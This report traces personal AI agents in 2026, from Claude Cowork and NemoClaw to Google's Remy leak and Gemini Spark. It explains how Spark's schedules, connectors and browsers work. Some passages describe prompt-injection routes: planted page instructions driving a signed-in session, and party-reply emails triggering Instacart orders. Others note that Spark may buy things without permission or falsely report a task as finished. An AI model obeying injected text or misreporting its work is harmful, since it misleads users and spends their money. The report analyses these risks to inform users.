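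Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026 as a research preview, only in its Mac app. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it was at first limited to subscribers of the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan four days later, to company plans on January 23, and to Windows on February 10. Cowork was therefore available to every paying customer in under a month. Google's Gemini Agent, which had started on Google's most expensive plan in November, had no comparable expansion that winter.

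The user gives Claude access to a folder, where it can read, change and create files. Anthropic's examples include sorting and renaming everything in a downloads folder, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. With the user's permission, Claude can also draw on connected apps, and it can use web pages through Anthropic's Chrome extension. It makes a plan, works through it and reports on progress. The user can add tasks without waiting for the first to finish.

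Claude cannot read or edit a folder or connected app unless the user has given it access. Anthropic also says that Claude will ask before taking "any significant actions". Unlike the access limit, this approval step may depend on Claude's judgement of each case, because something has to decide which actions are significant, and Anthropic's launch page doesn't list them.

Limiting Claude to one folder does not protect the files inside it. Anthropic warned at launch that Claude could delete local files if told to and might misread an instruction. Someone who asks it to "clear out the old versions" of a contract could lose the signed one. A cautious user would share a copy of the folder, which takes only extra disk space and makes most mistakes reversible.

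In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) said he had been calling Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool" that mainly needed a friendlier interface. Cowork provided that interface, but at this point it was still less of a personal agent than OpenClaw. It had no heartbeat, and users brought it tasks, whereas OpenClaw could message its owners unprompted.

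### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia offered by early May

Three more large companies entered the market for personal AI agents that spring. Their products were at different stages of development and were meant for different users.

| Agent or package | Where it ran | Model | State in early May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The owner's computer or a rented server | Any of several | Free download |
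| Claude Cowork | The user's desktop app | Claude | Open to all paid plans |
| OpenAI's Codex | Desktop app, with links to other services | OpenAI's | Released, with memory in preview |
| Microsoft's Copilot Cowork | Microsoft's cloud | Claude | Early access for companies |
| Nvidia's NemoClaw | The owner's computer or a server | Nvidia's Nemotron by default | Early test version |

On April 16, OpenAI followed Anthropic in extending its coding agent beyond coding, with an update that let Codex operate the user's computer, remember preferences and take on repeatable work. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) still introduced it as a tool for developers, more than three million of whom used it each week. But Codex could now schedule future work for itself and resume tasks over days or weeks, and teams were already using its automations to follow conversations in Slack, Gmail and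 Notion, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) described the update as an expansion into office work and groundwork for a planned "super app".

On March 9, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, which Kahn (2026) described as built on top of Anthropic's Claude Cowork. It uses the same harness but runs in the customer company's part of Microsoft's cloud, where it can draw on email, Teams conversations, calendars and shared files, according to IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant*. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that it turns a request into a plan and carries it out across the user's apps and files.

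Few people could use Copilot Cowork yet. In *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*, a notice to administrators of company accounts, Microsoft restricted it to premium licence holders in an early-access programme. It was available only in English, and Microsoft had not yet given a date for general release. Microsoft (2026) told administrators in April that users could pause, adjust or stop a task at any point. Nadella had compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by early May Microsoft was reportedly testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on it, with its own staff.

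Evans thought the Anthropic deal might mean that Microsoft's loose ties to OpenAI left it free to pick the best technology on the market, or that it had come to depend on other companies' plans. Either way, one of the largest software companies in the world had chosen a competitor's harness, which suggests Anthropic looked far ahead that March.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, released free software for running OpenClaw more safely rather than an assistant of its own. The software, NemoClaw, has been available as an early preview since March 16. Nvidia's *Overview* describes a sandbox in which the agent starts with no access. If the agent tries to contact an internet address the rules don't cover, the sandbox blocks the connection and asks the person in charge whether to allow it. According to Nvidia, a separate program enforces these rules from outside the agent,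 so a model that has followed an injected instruction cannot simply switch them off. The agent could still do damage through an address the rules allow, for instance by sending a foolish email through a permitted mail service.

In its announcement, Nvidia promoted its desktop machines as "agent computers" that could run personal agents "privately and for free". This is true only for people who already own the machine and run the model on it. The standard setup in Nvidia's documentation sent the agent's requests to a Nemotron model in the cloud, so the contents of prompts left the owner's machine. Owners could change this, and could also use models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*. Nvidia told people not to use the early version for real work. It has an obvious interest in promoting agents, since agents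 that run all day use many chips.

### The evidence that Google thought itself behind

In April 2026 The Information reported that Google DeepMind had formed a "strike team" to improve its coding models (summarized in Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?*, 2026). Its leader was Sebastian Borgeaud, an engineer who had earlier run pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, were also involved. Some DeepMind engineers believed Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's.

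The report also quoted an internal memo in which Brin wrote, "We must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", and said he wanted Google's models to become "primary developers". Agentic execution presumably means using tools to complete long tasks, as opposed to answering well. This fits McNamee's report in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that the team focused on long coding tasks, where a model has to read many files and work out what the user intends.

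All of this information was leaked. Three unnamed people described the team and its leader, and Google did not publish the memo. Both second-hand accounts rely on the same report, so their agreement is not additional evidence. The memo is the strongest evidence because it gives a senior figure's own words. But it was meant to motivate staff, which gave its author a reason to make any gap sound urgent. In its statement to The Information, Google did not acknowledge a gap. A spokesperson said that large numbers of staff were adopting the internal AI coding tools and that this was speeding up the company's work on models.

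In January Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was written with AI. In February Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said on a call with investors that the share at Google was around 50%. Reports on the strike team compared these two company statements, which makes Anthropic look as if it has a two-to-one lead.

The two companies' figures may not measure the same thing. McNamee describes Anthropic's as code written "using AI" and Google's as code written by coding agents, which would exclude lines finished by a simpler autocomplete tool. In a ten-line change, for example, an agent might draft eight lines and autocomplete might supply one, while the programmer types one and then rewrites three of the agent's. AI would have been used on 100% of the change, but an agent would have drafted 80% of it and written 50% of the final lines.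 Neither McNamee nor Android Authority explains how either company counted.

Even if both companies used the same definition, the gap would partly reflect differences in their code. Google has decades of private code and in-house tools that public training data doesn't include. That is a reason to train models on the company's own code, as the strike team reportedly planned to do. Google could not release those models to the public, but they could help improve models it could release. Meanwhile, Google was tracking how much employees used its internal coding tool, Jetski, and requiring some to attend training. This could mean that some employees were reluctant to use Jetski, but large companies also require training on tools that work well.

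These leaks suggest that some of Google's leaders and engineers thought its models were behind at long coding tasks, as does the transfer of Mariner staff to more urgent work in March. None of the leaks mentions a personal assistant. Whether being behind at coding also meant being behind in personal agents depends on how much the two have in common.

### Why skill at coding carries over, and where it doesn't

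Coding and other computer work have a lot in common, because code can do so much of what people do on a computer. Willison argued that a coding agent can help with any task that can be done by running programs or typing commands, which covers nearly everything for a user who knows how to ask. In Anthropic's example of the expense screenshots, the agent lists the files, reads the amounts, writes a small program to build the spreadsheet and add up the columns, runs it, finds an error, corrects the program and runs it again. A programmer fixing a bug goes through the same cycle. A model that loses track partway through a long task will do both jobs badly.

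Coding is also unusually good training for a model. Software comes with tests that pass or fail in seconds, so a company can let a model attempt thousands of tasks and reward the attempts that work, without a person marking each one. The habits this builds, such as checking a result before moving on, are also useful for tasks like filling in a tax form.

During these months, Anthropic developed Cowork, its agent for office work, from Claude Code, and OpenAI adapted Codex for office work too. If Google's models trailed in coding, Brin could reasonably worry about its agents for other work as well as the effect on its own programmers.

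But no test can show whether an agent has booked the right hotel. The booking may go through without error and still be for a room above a nightclub, or for the weekend when the user's sister is visiting. The agent would need to know things the user has never written down. It would also need to judge when a question is worth interrupting the user for, and a coding agent gets little practice at that when the programmer is sitting in front of it.

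A personal agent's mistakes are also harder to undo than a coding agent's. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can reverse a bad change in a few minutes, but a sent email can't be taken back. A personal inbox is more exposed to prompt injection than a programmer's files, because strangers can write to the inbox while colleagues write most of the files. Some errands still require the agent to use a web page.

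Steinberger built the most popular agent of the winter, with a lot of help from coding models. He still thought an agent for his mother would need "a much broader change", which was one of his reasons for joining OpenAI.

### The case that Google was ahead

One could reasonably argue that none of this mattered much, because Google had products people already used, the information in them and cheap computing, which are the hardest things to copy. Gmail and Android took many years to build, while a better model can arrive within months.

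Evans offered a little support for this view in March, when Google added Gemini to Maps. People could now ask where to charge a dying phone without a long wait for coffee. The information was probably in Maps already but hard to find. Evans thought the feature was valuable, fairly obvious, and difficult for Apple to match, and Microsoft, which had no maps, compared badly. He was commenting on a single feature that answered questions rather than carrying out tasks. But the same advantage would apply to an agent planning an afternoon of errands, since rivals couldn't get the map information just by asking the user for access.

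In email, however, Google's advantage is mostly convenience, because anyone can give a rival's agent access to their Gmail account. OpenClaw's users were already letting it read their inboxes, and Claude could reach connected apps. But convenience matters a lot to people who would never set up a connection, let alone install a gateway on a spare computer. OpenClaw's maintainer had told these same people not to use it.

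The heartbeat is the clearest example of the computing argument. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, an agent that checks in every half hour with its full history would cost about $4.80 a day, or $144 a month, which nobody can sell for $20 a month. Google designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so it should be able to supply the same work for less. Careful design reduces that advantage, though. If each check starts with an empty history, the cost at the same token price falls to between $3 and $7 a month, which a company that rents its computers can also afford.

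Google could reach more people than any of its rivals, but it needed a more reliable agent before it could safely do so. If a fault made an agent delete the wrong email for one user in 100,000 each week, it would affect two people a week among 200,000 hobbyists who knew the risk, but 10,000 a week among a billion users, most of whom had never thought about it. Evans's point about unpredictable assistants therefore applied to Google more than to almost anyone, and it may explain some of the company's slowness just as well as the state of its models does.

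## May 2026: the Remy leak and whether Remy became Gemini Spark

On May 5, 2026, the day after Google closed Project Mariner, Business Insider's *Google is building an AI agent* (2026) reported that Google employees were testing a personal agent called Remy internally. The headline presented it as a possible "answer to OpenClaw". Two weeks later, Google announced Gemini Spark without mentioning Remy. Remy and Spark were probably the same product, or nearly so, but the evidence is circumstantial.

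### What Business Insider reported

Business Insider obtained an internal document and cited two people familiar with the project, according to UC Today's *Meet Remy* (2026). Employees were using Remy in a staff-only version of the Gemini app. Bathgate's *Google is building its own OpenClaw alternative* (ITPro) adds that Remy was in internal testing ("dogfooding"), that it would connect to many of Google's services, and that no release date was known. Google declined to comment on the leak, according to Techstrong's *Google prepares to launch Remy*.

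The outlets that retold the story mostly quote the same three sentences from inside Google, about 60 words in all. One describes a "24/7 personal agent". Another describes "a true assistant that can take actions on your behalf" rather than only answer questions or generate content. According to the third, Remy can watch for things that matter to the user, handle complex tasks proactively and learn the user's preferences over time.

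UC Today attributes that third sentence's claims to the two people. But Bathgate, eWeek and 9to5Google's *Google preps ‘Gemini Agent’ as your ’24/7 digital partner’* all quote the sentence word for word as an internal description, so UC Today probably mixed up the sources. If the sentence came from a document, nearly everything public about Remy's abilities came from promotional copy, and the two people were the source only for its stage of testing and its links to other Google services.

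eWeek noted that nobody outside Google knew how much Remy could do by itself or how it handled permissions. The quoted promotional copy also doesn't indicate whether Remy ran on the user's device or in a data centre.

### What other outlets added

Coverage of Remy soon grew from dozens of words to thousands, and some of the additions were guesses. Bathgate's explicitly labelled guess was that Remy would run by default on Gemma 4, an open Google model that people can download and run on their own machines, and call on Gemini models for harder work. Bathgate reasoned that OpenClaw had become popular as an assistant on people's own computers. Google had also just made Gemma 4 up to two and a half times faster on Apple's M4 chip, and the M4 Mac Mini is a favourite computer for running OpenClaw. But the internal description had Remy "powered by Gemini", and Spark turned out to run on Gemini 3.5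 in Google's cloud.

Two articles explain the name differently. Android Authority's *Google may already be testing a 'deeply integrated' agentic solution* (2026) takes it as a reference to *Ratatouille*, the animated film in which a rat named Remy cooks by steering a kitchen boy's hands. *Google prepares to launch Remy* derives it from a Latin word for an oarsman, since the agent does the hard work for the user. Neither gives a source.

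Readers could easily mistake the comparisons with rival products for part of the leak. Business Insider made the OpenClaw comparison itself, in its headline. T3's *Meet Google's next AI secret agent* also made its own comparison, to Claude Cowork. The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* called the work "a direct response" to the lead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and credited Business Insider only with the description of Remy. UC Today mentioned the same three companies without attributing the comparison to anyone, and misdated Microsoft's March launch of Copilot Cowork to April.

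None of these accounts attributes the comparisons with Claude Cowork, Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft to Business Insider. Business Insider may still have mentioned some of the companies as background. eWeek, UC Today and T3 all describe OpenClaw as an agent that responds to messages and does research, and the first two add that OpenAI hired its creator. They probably took that from the same article.

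The Decoder also wrote that Google had shut down an earlier agent project "to make it happen". But no one had reported that the staff Google moved off Mariner in March went to Remy, and Android Authority wrote on May 7 that it was unclear whether they had.

*Google's internal agent is called Remy*, published by the anonymous website Clauday, made the strongest claim. It claimed that the leaked document "explicitly names OpenClaw" as the reason for Google to ship faster. The outlets that quote the document don't mention this, though it would have been the most newsworthy detail. Business Insider's headline also makes the claim doubtful, because an editor with a Google document naming OpenClaw as the target would hardly have written that Remy "could be" an answer to it.

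*Google prepares to launch Remy* has a similar problem. It quotes internal documents as calling the future Gemini a "complete digital operator" and lists abilities such as drafting email replies, but the other accounts mention neither the phrase nor those abilities. It also wrongly says that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw, when OpenAI hired the project's developer. The article presents the link to OpenClaw as the view of industry analysts, but one of them, Jack Gold, was only repeating the news when he wrote that Remy "is rumored to be an OpenClaw competitor".

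Another analyst in the article, Mitch Ashley of the Futurum Group, said that an agent spanning work, school and home could act with an employee's work credentials across consumer services, where the employer's security team has little control. His point doesn't depend on the leak's details.

### From "Gemini Agent" to "Gemini Spark"

The better evidence about Google's plans came from teardowns of its Android apps. Anyone can download an app's package file and decompile it, which means turning it back into roughly readable code. The code includes strings, the short pieces of text that the app displays on its screens and buttons.

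On Monday, May 4, Google released version 17.20 of its Google app to beta testers. Its text strings described a new version of Gemini Agent, which Google had offered AI Ultra subscribers since November. The new version greeted users with "What can I get done for you today?" and included the line "Your 24/7 digital partner". It could communicate with other people, share documents and make purchases, using the web, connected apps and skills. 9to5Google published the strings the next day, at most a few hours after the Remy report, and thought they referred to the same big upgrade as the report. Google had released the beta before the report appeared, so it could not have written the strings in response.

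The interface had separate sections for completed, in-progress and scheduled tasks, and for tasks that needed the user's input. Project Mariner had kept a similar list of tasks that needed attention. Any program that runs several tasks at once needs a list like this, so the similarity is only weak evidence that Mariner's designers worked on the new agent.

On May 14, Google released beta 17.23, in which the agent had a new name. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app* (2026) reported that some testers could already see Spark in the app, with separate tabs for chat and the agent. Jetstream's *Gemini Agent Rebrands to “Gemini Spark”* (2026) printed part of the code. One message told AI Ultra subscribers that "Gemini Agent" would be available again when their usage limit reset. The message next to it was identical except that it used the name "Gemini Spark"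 and had "spark" added to the end of its internal label. Google was evidently still replacing the old name with the new one.

The same day, the X user Fandu found a welcome screen for "Gemini Spark BETA" hidden in the web version of Gemini. TestingCatalog's *Google prepares Gemini Spark AI Agent ahead of I/O launch* (2026) included the screen's full text and was the first of these accounts to connect the new name with the leak. It described Spark as continuing "the same direction previously tracked under the internal 'Remy' codename" and as building on the existing Gemini Agent. TestingCatalog did not say that Spark was Remy, and it cited no source inside Google for the link.

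Within a day, screenshots appeared from people who had managed to switch Spark on, though Google had still confirmed nothing. According to Android Authority's *Gemini's Spark agent has leaked* (2026), they showed an agent that could work across several Google apps in one task and let users write their own skills. The article compared Spark with Claude Cowork and reported TestingCatalog's view that it would be able to control Chrome and use local files, but perhaps not operate the whole computer.

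Google announced Spark on May 19, as Android Authority reported that day in *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* (2026). In its launch post, Google said it would release Spark to trusted testers that week and to AI Ultra subscribers in the United States the following week.

The beta text almost certainly described Spark. Two of the three example tasks on Google's help page for the product, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, match the leaked ones word for word. Both versions offer to unsubscribe the user from "emails lists", a mistake that two writers working separately would be unlikely to both make.

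### The warning about purchases

The welcome screen text, published by TestingCatalog, partly answered eWeek's question about permissions. In it, Google told users that Spark was designed to ask before taking sensitive actions but "may do things like share your info or make purchases without asking". Google also told them to supervise Spark and not to rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice.

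The May 4 beta had a milder version of the warning. Its strings listed purchases among the things the agent could do and included a warning that it could "make mistakes and expose data unintentionally", but the strings 9to5Google quoted did not mention buying things without permission. Google made the warning more specific over the next ten days, perhaps because testing had turned up an unauthorized purchase or because a lawyer had asked for the change.

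The warning describes a possible failure, not a setting. Android Authority wrote on May 15 that users could choose to let Spark work without human review, but the published welcome text doesn't include that option. The failure could occur if, for example, a user asks an agent to book a table for a birthday and the restaurant takes a £40 deposit on booking. If the model handles the task as a reservation, it may never reach the step where it should ask about a purchase.

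In its launch post five days later, Google said Spark was "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions, but left out the welcome screen's warning that there could be exceptions. The two statements are consistent, since a product can sometimes fail to behave as designed.

### What app teardowns and leaked descriptions can prove

A teardown can prove that a particular version of an app contained certain text, and so that someone at Google had written it by the time that version was released. Anyone can check this by decompiling the same file. Comparing two versions can also show a change, so the move from "Gemini Agent" to "Gemini Spark" is about as certain as anything in this story.

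A teardown can't prove that a feature works or that the company will release it. 9to5Google warns in each of these articles that Google may never ship the features and that its own reading of the code may be wrong. The Spark teardowns look impressive partly because Spark came out, while people quickly forget the strings found for features that were abandoned.

On May 3, two days before the first public report on Remy, Fandu posted that Gemini contained a new model named "Spark Robin", described as "Rich Visual Response". TestingCatalog included that post in its article about the agent. The description sounds more like a model for making illustrated answers than one for clearing an inbox, and the word "Spark" in both this name and Gemini Spark may be a coincidence. Android Authority suggested that Gemini Spark might rely on a separate model, but Google's announcement named only Gemini 3.5.

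Jetstream concluded from the word "ultra" in the labels that Spark would remain a benefit for AI Ultra subscribers. That was right at launch, but by July 16 subscribers on Google's cheaper Pro plan in the United States were also getting access, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). The code had shown only that Ultra subscribers would see a message about their limits, which didn't exclude anyone else.

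If the leaked Remy document was genuine, people at Google wanted to offer an agent that worked around the clock and learned its user's habits, but Remy may not have been able to do this in May. The phrase "learn your preferences over time" might refer to a sophisticated model of the user or to a simple text file listing details such as the user's favourite airline.

Neither kind of evidence contains both names. The quoted parts of the document mention Remy but not Gemini Spark, while the strings that 9to5Google and Jetstream published contain "Gemini Agent" and "Gemini Spark" but not Remy. Outsiders connected Remy to Gemini Spark by comparing the descriptions.

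### Whether Remy became Spark

The table compares the internal description of Remy with the two sets of beta text and Google's launch post.

| | Remy, reported May 5 | Beta text, May 4 and 14 | Gemini Spark, announced May 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | "24/7 personal agent for work, school, and daily life" | "Your 24/7 digital partner"; later "your everyday AI agent, ready 24/7" | "24/7 personal AI agent" |
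| Difference from a chatbot | Takes actions as well as answering | Acts on the web and in connected apps | Goes from answering questions to being "an active partner" |
| Working unprompted | Monitors things and handles tasks proactively | Runs scheduled tasks | Runs recurring tasks and responds to triggers |
| Learning about the user | Learns preferences over time | Understands the user better with use | Learns skills that the user teaches it |
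| Connections | "Deeply integrated across Google" | Connected apps, signed-in websites, location | "Deeply integrated" with Gmail, Docs and other Google work apps |
| Asking first | Not in the quoted sentences | Should ask, but may not | Should ask |

The simplest reading is that Spark is Remy renamed. Both were agents inside the Gemini app, and Google described both as personal, proactive and available 24/7. The launch post also repeats the Remy document's main contrast, between a program that answers questions and one that acts "on your behalf". The beta used a different name, "Gemini Agent", but that could have been a provisional name for customers, with Remy as the staff codename and Spark as the final name.

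Some of the shared wording is weak evidence that Remy became Gemini Spark. "24/7" and "proactive" are stock phrases for this kind of product, and almost any company would describe a personal agent as one that acts for the user. The place and timing are stronger evidence. Google had text for a round-the-clock agent in its public app on May 4, employees were reportedly testing one in the staff version of the Gemini app on May 5, and Google announced one for the Gemini app on May 19.

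Two doubts that Android Authority raised on May 7 count against this reading. Business Insider's sources had not made clear whether Google meant Remy for the public or only to make its own staff more productive, and a launch at I/O seemed too soon because Remy was still in internal testing. Android Authority still leaned towards a public release because of the words "work" and "school". A tool for employees would have little reason to advertise help with school. The timing is also less odd than it seemed then, because by May 4 Google had already written the greeting and warnings that customers would see, which companies tend to do late in a project.

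A week later, Android Authority's *Google’s upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) described Remy as one of the "internal projects" in which Google had experimented with agents, and Spark as the apparent next step. This fits a second reading, that Remy was one of several efforts Google merged into Spark. However, the article offers no new evidence about Remy and may only be summarising earlier coverage.

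There are better reasons to think that Spark came from several projects. In the code, it took over the existing Gemini Agent's name slot and at least one of its messages. Google also built it on Antigravity, a separately named harness. Josh Woodward, the vice-president in charge of the Gemini app and Google Labs, said in an interview around the time of I/O that Labs projects often start with small teams working without much oversight, according to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *Head of Gemini*. Working that way, Google may well have had two or three half-finished assistants by the spring.

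But the merger and renaming accounts could both be true. That would be the case if one team built Remy's memory and scheduling, the Gemini Agent team supplied the browser control, and staff tested the result as Remy until the marketing department chose another name. The accounts differ in substance only if Remy was a minor part of what became Spark, or if Google dropped much of Remy along the way. No public information indicates whether either happened.

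The remaining possibility is that Remy and Spark were separate. Google is big enough to build the same thing twice, and it announced another agent, Daily Brief, at the same event as Spark. Daily Brief, the successor to CC, is a poor candidate for Remy because it doesn't carry out errands. If Remy was a different agent altogether, Google would have had two always-on personal agents for the same app in the same fortnight, and would never have released the one that leaked to customers. That is possible, but it would leave unexplained why employees were testing a different agent just before Spark's launch.

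The number of articles linking the two names adds little evidence that Remy became Spark, because they all relied on the same leak and the same strings, and none cited a person at Google who had used both names. 9to5Google connected the Remy report with the beta text on the first day, TestingCatalog connected Remy with Spark nine days later, and other sites repeated or adapted the idea.

As of early December 2026, neither Google nor any named current or former employee is known to have publicly confirmed that Remy became Spark. The launch post does not mention Remy, and neither does the summary of Woodward's interview, though that summary was machine-made and could have left it out. These omissions are little evidence either way, because companies seldom discuss codenames they never meant to publish. Google did name CC as the origin of Daily Brief, but CC was a public experiment.

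On this evidence, Spark was most likely the product that employees had been testing as Remy, combined with parts of Google's other agents. If so, staff had it at least three weeks before the first paying subscribers did. An internal page that mentions both names, or an account from someone who worked on the project, could settle the question.

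## May to July 2026: how Gemini Spark works and what limits it

The agent Google released to the public was called Gemini Spark. By the end of July 2026, Google was offering it in most countries where the Gemini app works. OpenClaw and Claude Cowork could already do much of what Spark does, but Spark takes little setup, which makes the limits on what it can do without asking the user more important.

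### The model, the harness and the machine

At launch, Spark ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's faster, cheaper models. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Kurian (2026), in *Everything Google Cloud customers need to know coming out of Google I/O*, reported that 3.5 Flash scored 83.6% on MCP Atlas, a test of tool use, and often cost less than half as much as comparable models. Thomas Kurian runs Google Cloud and was selling the model to customers, but a cheap model is still a sensible choice for an agent that may call it a hundred times for one task.

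On July 21 Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and cut the price of its most-used Flash tier (PPC Land, 2026). The new model builds on 3.5 Flash and uses tokens more efficiently, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It isn't clear when Spark switched to it. On July 29 Google's Australian team described Spark as "Driven by Gemini 3.5" in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), but a day later Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces Gemini Spark, a 24/7 AI Agent, in India* (2026) named 3.6 Flash as Spark's model. The Australian team may have reused text from May, or Google may have changed the model in one country before another.

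The harness is Antigravity, which Google also offers to programmers for building software with agents. Willison (2026) found four products under that name, including a desktop app and a command-line tool, and was puzzled that Google mentioned Antigravity in its public answers about Spark. Willison guessed that Spark runs on the program that underlies some of these products. If so, Google did what Anthropic had done with Cowork and gave a coding harness a simpler interface.

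Sundar Pichai told the I/O audience that Spark "runs on dedicated virtual machines on Google Cloud", according to CRN's *Google CEO Explains 6 ‘Big’ AI And Gemini Launches*, so a task can continue with the laptop closed or the phone locked. Google's current help page, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, seems to contradict this. In a list of what happens when the user turns Spark off, it says schedules will not run "if your device is off". But the same page also warns about schedules that run while the user is offline, so the line is probably a mistake, or applies only to jobs that need the user's own computer. Anyone relying on a scheduled job could test it once with the laptop shut.

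### Apps, schedules and skills

Spark works mainly in Google Workspace, the company's mail, calendar and document programs. It can search, draft, forward and label email, accept invitations, move or cancel meetings, rename or delete files in Drive, and write documents, spreadsheets and slides. The version that subscribers got in May did less. Google added links to its note-taking and to-do apps, Keep and Tasks, on June 29, according to its change log. Until July 14, Spark could not edit existing spreadsheets and presentations, or any file shared with other people.

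Users have to turn on Spark and connect Workspace to Gemini before Spark can work with Gmail, Docs and Sheets, although Google's Australian team wrote that it connects to them "with zero setup required". They don't have to install a server or copy a software key, as they would with OpenClaw.

Spark got connections to other companies' services later than the launch suggested. On May 19, Google said that MCP connections to the design service Canva, the restaurant-booking service OpenTable and the grocery service Instacart were "launching today", but this applied to the Gemini app, and Spark would get them "in the coming weeks". Google began adding them to Spark on July 1, and followed with Dropbox and the property site Zillow on July 7. The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) described emailing tasks to the agent at its own Gmail address,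 but Google's launch post listed that among abilities still to come.

On June 29, Google began letting users connect Spark to any MCP server by entering its web address. A hobbyist could connect a home-heating controller this way, or a small firm could connect its stock list. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google tells users in its revised privacy notice that it neither monitors nor secures these connections. They could expose the user's data, passwords, devices and accounts.

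Two examples from the Australian team show how Spark's schedules and skills work together. In one, the user asks Spark to read the last 50 emails they wrote, turn them into a style guide and save it as a skill named "ghostwriter". In the other, Spark checks the previous month's invoices on the first of each month, reports price rises and drafts cancellation emails. If the user set up both, Spark would write the cancellation emails in the user's own style.

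### The block party list

Josh Woodward, who runs the Gemini app, gave two demonstrations of Spark at I/O. In the first, Spark gathered material from documents, messages and chats, then drafted an email in Woodward's style (Gizmodo, 2026). In the second, Spark found the people who had replied to a block party invitation and made a document listing what each would bring. The document updated automatically when another email about the party arrived.

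Gizmodo describes only the result, but Google's documentation is enough to reconstruct the steps. The host types the request into the Gemini app. Gemini 3.5 Flash generates a Gmail search request, and the Antigravity harness runs the search and returns the replies. The model extracts the names and dishes and generates a request to create a Google Docs file. Because the host also asked for updates, Spark saves a schedule that is triggered by new emails about the party. A panel beside the conversation lists the completed steps, the files Spark has read or changed, and the schedule, which the host can pause.

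Two days later a neighbour writes that she is bringing potato salad instead of crisps, and that her brother's family is coming too. Her email starts a new run in Google's cloud, whether or not the host's laptop is open. The model has to find the neighbour's line in the document, replace the dish, and decide whether to add a line for the brother's family. It could easily add the salad and leave the crisps. If Spark handled each reply correctly 98% of the time, and errors were independent, a list built from 40 replies would be entirely right only about 45% of the time. It would contain roughly one error on average, which is tolerable for a party but less so for a wedding caterer's list of allergies, a job similar to another of the Australian examples.

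The host will probably want the neighbours to see the list. In May, the document in a setup like this had to be private because Spark could not yet edit shared files. It can now, but Google requires the user to review and confirm planned edits to a shared document. Spark can apparently keep a private list up to date on its own, but the host may have to approve every change to a shared one. The rule is reasonable, since a bad edit to a shared file affects other people, but it removes some of the demonstration's appeal.

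The trigger also lets other people start the agent by sending an email that looks like a reply to the invitation. If the host has linked Instacart and asked Spark to order anything missing from the list, Spark could add items from such an email to the shopping cart.

### Two browsers

When no app connection exists, Spark can use a website through the remote browser in Google's cloud or through the user's own Chrome. ConductAtlas dates the first privacy text about the remote browser to May 21, so it was part of the plan from the start. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced the link to Chrome on July 30 for users in the United States. The link relies on auto browse, a Chrome feature Google released in January.

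Coimbra and Dsilva, who manage the Gemini app's development, give the example of scheduling viewings for apartments the user has saved on a property site. This task suits the user's own Chrome, where the user is already signed in and Spark can see the saved list. The remote browser is enough for looking up public information, such as a museum's opening hours, and it keeps Spark away from everything else the user has open.

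Chrome asks for permission the first time Spark connects to it on a given computer. After that, Spark should ask for confirmation at the start of every browsing task. The user gets a plan to review, but approving it also lets Gemini choose which sites to use and share personal information with those sites. For the apartment viewings, that could include the user's name, phone number and the hours when they are out at work.

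Gemini also asks before using Google Password Manager to sign in to a site, and the password manager does not share the password with Gemini, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Chrome keeps a list of the sites where the user has allowed this sign-in, and the user can remove any of them.

The model never has the password, so it can't copy it into an email or a web form. But the account is still exposed. Once the password manager has signed in, Spark has an open session and could cancel a viewing or change a delivery address. An attacker who had planted instructions on the page could get Spark to do the same without needing the password.

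The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends Spark's browsing but not its task. Gemini then looks for another way to continue, perhaps with the remote browser or another tool, though it may also give up. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press the Stop button in Spark's text box. Someone who sees Spark booking the wrong flat and presses the side panel button may find that the booking continues in the remote browser, which runs on another computer.

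### What "designed to ask you first" covers

Google's pages contain several kinds of exception to the launch post's promise that Spark was "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions. The Australian team repeated that promise almost word for word in July.

Some exceptions are deliberate, such as the bulk changes to private to-do items. Google's separate rule for shared files suggests that Spark may also edit private files without asking, although "modifying your data" is on Google's general list of actions that need approval. After a Workspace action, Google offers a link to the app, where the user can reverse the change. This works for a spoiled paragraph or a meeting moved to the wrong day, but not for an email that has already been sent.

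Others are mistakes Gemini can make. In its help page for auto browse, Google lists "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission" among them. Gemini may also put the wrong quantity in a cart or report a job as finished when it isn't. The welcome screen that leaked in May carried a similar warning about purchases. Google adds that the user is responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. Google gives no figure in either help page for how often Gemini fails to ask permission.

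Users would need to know which stops depend on the model recognising a risky action and which are enforced by separate software, but Google mostly doesn't explain this. The sign-in permission looks like the second, firmer kind, because the password manager holds the password and can block its use. The pause before an email could be either kind, as phrases such as "is designed to" and "aims to" fit both.

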